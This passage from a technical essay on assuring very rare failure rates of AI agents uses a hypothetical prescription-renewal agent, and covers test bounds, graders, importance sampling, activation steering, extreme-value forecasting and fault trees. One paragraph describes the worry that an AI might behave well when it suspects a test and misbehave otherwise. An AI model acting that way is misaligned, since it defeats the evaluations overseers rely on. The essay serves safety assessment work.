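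P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An assessor who starts from ignorance must observe a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of another billion.

For a system that handles separate requests, the uniform prior gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that, after n tests without a failure, the next m requests will also be free of failures. After 10,000 clean tests, the prescription agent has an even chance of handling the next 10,000 requests without a dangerous renewal, and about a 1% chance of getting through a year of a million requests without one.

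Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic, since developers usually have some reason to believe that a program works. They asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the program had a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one example, the assessor had to start with a 46% probability that it would survive that long, which the test raised to 50%. Nearly all of the final confidence came from the initial belief, so the assessor would need other evidence to justify that belief.

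### A million years of testing

Engineers of life-critical aircraft systems reached the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that must have a failure probability of no more than 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, that requirement corresponds to a mean time to failure of

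10 / (−ln(1 − 10^−9)) ≈ 10^10 hours

With several copies running at once, the expected time until the first failure is this figure divided by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought such systems would usually be too expensive to allow more than ten copies. Their figures are also optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure leaves a wide margin of error. By the rule of three, the software would have to run about three times as long without failing to show at 95% confidence that it met the requirement.

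### Finding and fixing faults

When a program fails in testing, developers usually fix the fault and continue testing, so the program should fail less often over time. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times between failures to estimate how reliable the program is now. They use evidence from the whole history of debugging, which seems more efficient than starting again with each version.

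The gains from testing shrink quickly, however. Littlewood and Strigini report data from the debugging of a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 6,380 seconds, and the model's estimate of the mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold but the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold, so the ratio of the first to the second rose from 22 to about 70.

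This is because some faults cause failures far more often than others, as in the IBM products that Zhao describes. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and fixing them greatly reduces the failure rate. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one reduces the rate by less.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing six bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^−15 per input to meet the aviation requirement. If the trend continued, developers would reach that level by removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

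The latest fix may also have made the program worse. Growth models usually assume that fixes work, or average out the ones that don't. But Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. For safety-critical software, he suggests treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free testing since the last one.

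Under this rule, a developer who fixes a fault can end up with a higher bound than one who leaves it alone. Suppose the prescription agent approves a dangerous renewal on test 6,000, the vendor rewrites its instructions, and it passes the remaining 4,000 tests. The bound for the new version is 3/4,000, or 7.5 × 10^−4. If the vendor had left the agent alone and it had passed those same 4,000 tests, the bound would have been 4.7/10,000, or 4.7 × 10^−4. The fix probably helped, but the tests before it no longer count towards the bound. The vendor also can't safely assume that the change affected only one kind of request, because new instructions or further training can alter how a language model responds to requests that it used to handle correctly. A vendor who updates the agent every month can therefore collect at most a month's worth of evidence about each version, unless it can run tests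 much faster than patients send requests.

### When testing is enough

Direct testing works well for modest targets. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a failure probability of no more than one in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran about 46,000 tests on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its designers had originally required a failure probability of one in 10,000. The assessors who examined the available evidence for the plant's licence thought it supported only one in 1,000, but a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was good enough.

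The clinics could also use other safeguards so that the agent doesn't need to be as reliable. If the interaction checker stops 99 of every 100 dangerous renewals, the agent alone needs a failure rate of no more than 10^−5 to meet the overall target, and 300,000 failure-free tests would show that. But the checker must work equally well on the cases the agent gets wrong, and in experiments with several versions of the same program, the versions often failed on the same inputs.

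Butler and Finelli also acknowledge that slow systems, which receive inputs infrequently, are much easier to test than their headline figures suggest. Testing time depends on how many inputs the system receives in real use and how quickly testers can run each one. If each test takes a tenth of a second, it would take over a million years to show that a flight-control system receiving ten inputs a second meets the requirement, 32 years for a system receiving one input an hour, and 16 days for one receiving an input a month. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and that somebody has to check each answer.

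An AI agent can be tested faster than an aircraft computer because copies of it are cheap. If the prescription agent takes 20 seconds per request, one copy would need 19 years to run 30 million tests, but a thousand copies could finish in a week. Finding the requests and checking the results would be harder. The clinics have only a million real requests a year, and a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each test would need a million hours, more than 500 years of full-time work.

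Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster and cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the grading now limited what such tests could establish. Other writers often claimed that the two had set a universal limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5, which they denied. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence the assessor can collect.

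### Tests that are not independent

A vendor who can't find 30 million real requests will probably generate them from templates by changing the patient's name, the drug or the wording. If the prescription agent's 10,000 tests came from 500 templates, each template produced 20 prompts. In the extreme case where the agent either passes or fails all 20, the vendor has effectively run only 500 tests, and the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. That would allow 6,000 dangerous renewals a year instead of 300.

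Real cases usually lie between that extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe them with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike in their results than other prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m prompts per template, clustering multiplies the variance of the average score by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing n by this figure gives an effective number of tests.

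*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much this matters on two benchmarks. The first consists of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, and a small model's results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Results were much less correlated on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where differences between the code repositories that the tasks came from typically explained only 3.4% of the variance.

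Putting the effective number of tests into the rule of three gives a rough bound. Kaur warns that this is a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The table shows the results of both methods for 10,000 clean tests from 500 templates, using the correlations that Qiu found.

| Correlation within a template | Dangerous renewals a year, rough bound | Dangerous renewals a year, beta-binomial bound |
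|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.034 (programming tasks) | 490 | 390 |
| 0.74 (mathematics templates) | 4,500 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The rough method is too pessimistic in the middle rows, but both methods show that the bound can rise about tenfold or more when templates produce near-copies. Qiu's correlations come from tasks that models often passed and often failed, so they may not hold for a failure as rare as a dangerous renewal.

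A test with no failures can't show how correlated its results are, because every result is the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the error bars when results within a group resemble each other, but these are also zero when there are no failures. The assessor has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the agent, or how delays cluster on the same templates. Qiu found that this can work. Results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Writing more templates and generating fewer variants of each is safer still.

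Repeated runs of the same prompt cause the same difficulty, as in Tunctürk's test with nine hazard statements. Kaur gives another example from Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts with a harmful response. The rate per prompt is therefore about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur also counts a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each attack to the last reply, since the attacks then depend on each other.

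The choice of unit can lower a bound without any new data. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same components into 54 smaller units lowered the bound to 5.4%. The researchers based their safety claim on the 20 components and treated the lower figure as descriptive, but a vendor facing a deadline might base its claim on the lower figure.

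Published results often lack the details an assessor would need to check this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% need not mean zero failures, because of rounding. In a test of 10,000 requests, 49 failures would round to 0%.

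### Graders that miss failures

A failure that the grader overlooks counts as a pass. If the grader detects 80% of dangerous renewals, the chance that a test records one is 0.8p, so a clean test puts the upper bound on 0.8p. The bound on p itself is then

3/(0.8n) = 3.75/n

For 10,000 independent tests, this raises the upper bound on dangerous renewals from 300 to 375 a year. If the tests came from 500 templates, with a correlation of 1 between tests from the same template, the bound would rise further, to 7,500 a year.

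The 80% is itself an estimate. To measure it, an assessor can plant known dangerous renewals among the test results and count how many the grader finds. If the grader finds 40 out of 50, the true detection rate could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence. Using that figure raises the bound to 4.4 × 10^−4, and because either estimate could be wrong, the assessor can claim only 90% confidence in the result. When a clinical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls for similar evidence of how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

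False alarms are less of a problem. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one safe approval in 1,000, it would raise 30,000 false alarms in 30 million tests. Pharmacists could check these in about 1,000 hours at two minutes each, whereas checking every test would take a million hours. The vendor could therefore set the grader to flag anything doubtful, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous renewals.

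Dividing by 0.8 works only if the planted failures resemble the agent's real ones. A grader may reliably detect textbook drug interactions but miss a dangerous renewal when the patient's record omits a medicine the hospital started last week. The agent would approve the renewal because the entry is missing, and a grader reading the same record would pass it for the same reason. If all the agent's dangerous renewals were like this, the detection rate would be close to zero, and even 30 million clean tests would provide almost no evidence that the agent was safe. The planted cases should therefore include incomplete records, with the correct answer taken from a source that neither the agent nor the grader can see.

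## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on a failure rate, but it can't show how far below the bound the rate is. Estimating the rate itself by random testing costs even more. If each request fails with probability p, n independent requests produce about np failures, and the standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate, is

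√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

To get the relative standard error down to 10%, the assessor needs np = 100, or about a hundred failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes 100 million requests. At the clinics' target of 10^−7, it takes a billion, which is a thousand years of requests. Even a rougher estimate of a one-in-a-million rate, with a relative standard error of 50%, would take four million requests, or four years' worth.

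Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of rare failures with fewer tests by making failures more common during testing and correcting for this afterwards, by extrapolating from how close a model comes to failing, and by calculating the rate from the model's internal workings.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the prescription agent approves dangerous renewals only when the patient's record lacks a medicine that a hospital has just started. One request in 1,000 has such a record, and the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. An assessor who tests only these requests will see about 100 failures in 100,000 tests, whereas seeing that many among ordinary requests would take about 100 million tests. The assessor can divide the failure rate in the targeted tests by 1,000 to get the overall rate.

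This is a simple case of importance sampling. In general, the assessor chooses a test distribution Q that contains more of the risky requests than the real distribution P, draws n requests from Q and runs the agent on them. Each failure then gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), which is small if the test made that request much more common than it really is. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by n:

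p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · F(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the agent failed on request xᵢ and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q includes every kind of request on which the agent can fail. In the example it might not, because the agent might also fail on complete records, so the assessor should mix in some ordinary requests. The weights also have to be right. If hospital medicines are missing from one record in 200 rather than one in 1,000, the estimate is five times too low.

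Without importance weights, a search for failures does not give a failure rate. Suppose a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail, gets the agent to approve a dangerous renewal on its 500th attempt. This proves that the failure is possible, but the rate of one in 500 applies only to the red team's requests, and patients may send such requests often or almost never. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can calculate the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for the inputs it produces. Nobody can calculate this ratio for prompts that a person invents.

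The ratio is easier to calculate when the randomness comes from the model. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible token a probability. For a fixed request, an assessor can sample responses from an altered copy of the model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so small differences multiply. If the original model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the weight of a 200-token response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

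Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the resulting error into two parts. The square of the relative standard error is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the altered copy's failure rate and D measures how unevenly the copy amplifies the different ways of failing. With an unaltered model, r equals p and D is 0, which gives the cost of random testing again. If the copy fails 10% of the time and makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor, 900 samples are enough for a standard error of 10%.

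Uneven amplification can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose the agent's dangerous renewals come from either overlooking a drug interaction or misreading a dose, each with a probability of 5 × 10^−7. The altered copy overlooks interactions 10% of the time but misreads doses only once in ten million attempts. In 900 samples, the assessor will almost certainly see about 90 overlooked interactions and no misread doses. The estimate will then be about 5 × 10^−7, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 10%. If a misread dose appeared, its weight of 5 would push the estimate to more than 5,000 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average, but only because a tiny chance of an enormous overestimate balances a near-certain underestimate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor can't use the observed weights to certify that the copy covers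 failures nobody has seen.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering to make the altered copies. This method adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to make harmful responses more likely. The researchers also mixed the steered model with the original so that no response became impossible. They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random responses. Importance sampling matched the rates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates around 10^−4 from 500 samples.

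That comparison can't confirm estimates much below 10^−4, because the brute-force figures came from 10,000 samples per request and the researchers left out requests that produced no harmful response in those samples. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which the clinics wouldn't have if their vendor rented a model from another company. It also relies on an AI grader, which can make mistakes.

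Angell and colleagues also estimated how much wording affects the probability of a harmful response. When another model reworded each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3 with the riskiest rewording. The lower estimate is not very trustworthy, because nobody could check it by sampling and it may be another case of missed failures. Direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful responses after fewer samples. An assessor estimating the agent's failure rate across all patients would therefore have to sample requests as well as responses.

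Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the copy's weights. They train the copy to raise a related quantity, such as the probability of a command that the failure requires, so they don't need any examples of the failure to start with. They also penalise the copy for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10^−9. For events between 10^−7 and 10^−9 in their most easily verified set, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. On events below 10^−7, estimates from 128 samples of GPT-2 had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. However, the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, both tiny by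 current standards, and each test used a fixed input.

### Searching in stages

An assessor may not know in advance which requests are risky. Adaptive multilevel splitting instead works towards the failure in stages, using a score S for how close each test came to failing. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) · … · P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1))

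where reaching the last level, L_K, is the failure itself. For the prescription agent, S could be the probability that the agent gives to approving a renewal it ought to refuse.

The assessor starts with 1,000 requests drawn at random from real use, runs them all and sets L₁ at the score that the top 100 reach. The assessor then replaces the other 900 with copies of the top 100, changes each copy slightly at random, for example by swapping one medicine for another, and undoes any change that takes the score below L₁. The assessor also accepts or rejects changes by a rule that keeps the relative frequencies of the copies the same as in real use. The new set of 1,000 requests is used to set the next level, and the process repeats. If the agent fails after six stages that each kept a tenth of the requests, the estimated rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

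In the ideal case, where the changes make the copies fully independent, 1,000 requests per stage would give a standard error of about 23%, and 5,400 per stage would give 10%. The latter totals 32,400 requests instead of 100 million, although each round of changes requires more runs of the agent. As with importance sampling, the search needs the correction to produce an estimate. If the assessor kept every change that raised the score, the search might reach a failure sooner, but multiplying the stage probabilities would no longer give the probability of failure.

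The search depends on scores that rise as requests get closer to causing a failure. If the agent approves any renewal when one field of the record is blank, requests that nearly meet that condition may score no higher than others, and then the score cannot guide the search. Yang and colleagues report such a breakdown in a rival method that also moves through possible responses by small changes. It found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 10^−5.

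### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A query (a text sent to the model) can be dangerous even if it has not yet produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the fraction of responses that show the unwanted behaviour when the model responds to the query many times. Two queries that each passed a single test might have elicitation probabilities of 10^−9 and 10^−2, and most of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest values. The paper's method uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

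They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53 and 50% has a score of 0.37. Next they rank the queries by score and calculate S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, they assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

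log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the far tail is a straight line on this scale. The researchers give some reasons to expect a Gumbel here, by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, but the main support for the assumption is that the line often fits.

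They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds then follows from setting S = 1/n:

−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(Equation 5 of the preprint has log n − b instead, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Converting the score Q(n) back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

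Suppose an assessor tests the prescription agent on 1,000 queries, and the worst of them produces a dangerous renewal with probability 10^−6. The clinics want a forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries. Since b is the same for both, it cancels:

Q(100,000) = Q(1,000) − (log 100)/a = −2.63 − 4.61/a

| Fitted slope a | Forecast score | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −2.05 | 0.04% |
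| −5 | −1.70 | 0.4% |
| −4 | −1.47 | 1.3% |

With a hundred times as many queries, the worst one is between 400 and 13,000 times as likely to fail. The sign of b also matters, because with a slope of −5, the printed equation would give the worst of the original 1,000 queries a 99.5% chance of failure instead of one in a million.

The slope is hard to estimate precisely from ten points. Even if the tail is straight, ten scores can at best determine 1/a to within about a third, so a true slope of −5 could easily be estimated as anything from −4 to −8. The forecast for the worst query also understates the risk of the whole deployment, because other queries contribute and the worst one is sometimes worse than forecast. With a slope of −5, if the agent responded once to each of 100,000 queries from the same distribution, the chance of at least one dangerous renewal would be about 2.4%.

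Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether models would reveal dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast of the worst query | Straight line | Log-normal |
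|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. However, their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of over 2,000 on average. More test queries helped the straight-line method considerably but barely helped the log-normal method. The straight-line method was also better at forecasting how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method.

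The error rates may not carry over to current models, because the models tested, including Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and are several generations old. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a researcher can calculate from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, but a model can express the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses repeatedly and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but with a few hundred samples per query they could measure only fairly common behaviours, for which errors of several orders of magnitude are impossible.

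Obtaining the inputs for the forecast by repeated sampling is also difficult when failures are rare. An assessor would need around 100 million responses to a single query to learn that its elicitation probability is 10^−6. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling instead, which requires less computation. They used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, this was a much easier task than forecasting a deployment, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, and the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

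The extrapolation also assumes that the worst unseen queries are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. Suppose the agent approves any renewal from a clinic that still uses an old record format, and one query in 50,000 comes from such a clinic. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores would then be unaffected, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would still be 0.4%. But about two of the 100,000 would use the old format, and the agent would fail on both. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

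### Calculating the rate from the network's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. Its main worry is an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves otherwise. If such a system almost never mistakes a test for real use, a search may never find a failing input.

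The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example of how a network's internal structure could be used to estimate a tiny probability. In the example, a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are too large at the same time. If each is too large on one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But this estimate depends almost entirely on independence. If all 20 quantities rose together for a single reason, the probability would be 1/100.

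A more general version works through the network layer by layer. The assessor describes the inputs with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculates what the first layer does to it. The result is no longer a bell curve, so the assessor replaces it with the closest one and passes that to the next layer. The assessor then estimates the probability of failure from the distribution at the last layer. Each replacement introduces an error, and the usual measures of "closest" mostly reflect accuracy on typical inputs. An internal feature that tracks whether an action is lethal might add little to a description of ordinary inputs, so the approximation could drop it, even though it matters most for catastrophes.

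Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Center, compared this kind of approach with importance sampling on language models of one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular token as the most likely continuation of a random input. They selected tokens with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5, as measured from about 4.3 billion samples, but let each method run the model only about 65,000 times. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), their method based on the model's internals, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. In principle, 65,000 activations then yield over four billion artificial ones, enough to contain some very rare events.

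Importance sampling did better than QLD, and both did better than random sampling. The Center acknowledged that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling, but it is still interested in the approach, partly because searching for inputs can't work in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can easily estimate the probability of that code as 2^−256 by treating the output as random.

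The ranking has since become less clear. The importance samplers often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring method couldn't handle zeros, so they adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which an assessor wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) introduced a score that accepts zeros without this adjustment. They also ran multilevel splitting on the activations instead of the text, since a list of numbers is easier to change slightly than a sentence. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

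QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better than the new method when underestimates counted much more heavily. The clinics might prefer that bias, but they couldn't treat a QLD estimate as an upper bound, because QLD could still underestimate the rate of a particular failure. Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution had the wrong tail.

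Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 paper by Wu and others, whose method calculates activation distributions without sampling and can outperform random sampling on rare events. The paper covers networks with random weights and simple mathematical inputs, which are much easier to analyse than trained models. In *Probabilistic Methods*, the UK government's AI Security Institute still lists low-probability estimation as an open research problem and asks for methods that do better on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Even complete success on that benchmark would give only the probability of a single token from a small model, whereas a dangerous renewal depends on a sequence of tool calls, a patient's record and a checker that may miss the mistake.

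## Combining components whose failures are linked

A whole system may fail too rarely to measure even when its parts do not. Assessors can test the parts separately and multiply the bounds on their failure rates, but this assumes that the parts fail independently. Suppose an assessor wants to show that the prescription agent and its interaction checker together let through no more than three dangerous renewals per million requests. Testing them together takes about a million requests without a failure. If they fail independently, testing them separately takes only 10,300 tests. After 10,000 clean tests of the agent, the bound on its failure rate is 3 × 10^−4, and if the checker catches all of 300 planted dangerous renewals, the bound on its miss rate is 1%. Multiplying the two gives three per million. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the product has at least 90%. However, experiments since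 the 1980s have found that separately built components often do not fail independently.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes, which meet at gates. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the causes below it happen. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent causes A and B,

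P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) · P(B)

When the probabilities are small, the last term is negligible, so an OR gate roughly adds its causes.

For the prescription agent, the top event is a dangerous renewal that gets past the checker. It sits above an AND gate because the agent has to approve the renewal and the checker has to miss it. Suppose the agent approves dangerous renewals either because it overlooks an interaction (2 × 10^−4 per request) or because it misreads a dose (10^−4). The OR gate adds these probabilities, giving 3 × 10^−4, and the AND gate multiplies the sum by the checker's 1% miss rate, giving 3 × 10^−6 per request, or three a year.

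The tree also shows which combinations of events are enough to cause the top event. The smallest such combinations are called minimal cut sets, and here each contains two events, one of the agent's mistakes and a miss by the checker. If renewals that arrive by fax skipped the checker, some cut sets would contain only the agent's mistake, and the analyst would know to examine those first.

An event tree runs forwards, from one event to its possible outcomes. If the agent approves 300 dangerous renewals a year, the checker stops 297. If pharmacists then catch 80% of the remaining three, 0.6 a year reach a patient. The assessor can give each outcome its own severity, which a fault tree with a single top event doesn't allow.

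Both trees leave out any failure that nobody thought of. The probability at each branch of either tree also has to take into account everything that has already gone wrong, so the 1% for the checker should be its miss rate on renewals that the agent has wrongly approved.

### Small uncertainties over many steps

A long task resembles an OR gate with many causes, because any one failed step can make the whole task fail. If an agent takes n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the task succeeds with probability r^n. With 100 steps, that is 37% if r is 99%, 90% if r is 99.9% and 99% if r is 99.99%. An assessor who knows only that r is between 99% and 99.99% can't tell whether such a task will usually fail or almost always succeed, even though both figures look good for a single step.

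The range for the whole task's success rate depends on whether the steps' unknown failure rates are linked. Suppose the 100 steps use unrelated tools, and each tool's failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, regardless of the others. High and low rates then largely cancel out, and the task's success rate is very probably between 57% and 64%. But if one language model carries out all the steps, whatever makes it worse than expected at one step probably makes it worse at the others, and the range widens to roughly 37% to 99%.

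Testing the whole task avoids some of the problems of combining estimates for separate steps. After 300 clean tests of a single step, that step could still fail 1% of the time, and if all 100 steps were that bad, the task would fail 63% of the time. But after 300 clean runs of the whole task, the bound on its failure rate is 1%. Combining separate bounds wastes evidence because it assumes every step is as bad as its own tests allow. Runs of the whole task also include any interactions between the steps. An assessor should therefore test the longest chains the budget allows, and combine parts by calculation only where failures are too rare to measure by such tests.

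### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail for the same reason. For example, a patient's record that omits a medicine could mislead both the agent and the checker.

Take the agent's rate at its upper bound of 3 × 10^−4, or 300 dangerous approvals a year. If the checker misses 1% of them independently, three get through. Now suppose that 10% of the agent's failures also defeat the checker for a shared reason. All 30 of those get through, along with 1% of the other 270, for a total of about 33. In general,

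P(both fail) = p · [β + (1 − β) · m]

where p is the agent's failure rate, m is the checker's ordinary miss rate and β is the share of the agent's failures that also defeat the checker. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor.

Reducing the checker's ordinary miss rate hardly helps when β is this large. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only from 33 a year to 30. To meet their target of 10^−7 with this agent, the clinics would need a β of at most one in 3,000, even if the checker caught every other error.

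The best way to measure β is to run the checker on renewals that the agent has wrongly approved, but 10,000 clean tests contain none. The assessor could collect some from the targeted tests used for importance sampling, run the checker on them and weight the results the same way. If the checker missed about 11% of them, 33 a year would be a better estimate than three.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

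Two components can fail together even if they share no data and no code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a model of N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. If we choose two programmers at random, the chance that both their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

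P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently, and the variance of θ is the excess over that. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In this model the programmers work independently and never communicate, but their programs still tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

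The excess can be very large when failures are rare. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and a 0.01% chance on each of the rest. A single version then fails 0.51% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail 0.0026% of the time, but the true figure is 0.25%, about 96 times as high. A majority vote among three versions would be nearly useless. It would fail on half of the hard inputs, just as one version does, so the failure rate would fall only from 0.51% to 0.50%, compared with 0.008% if failures were independent.

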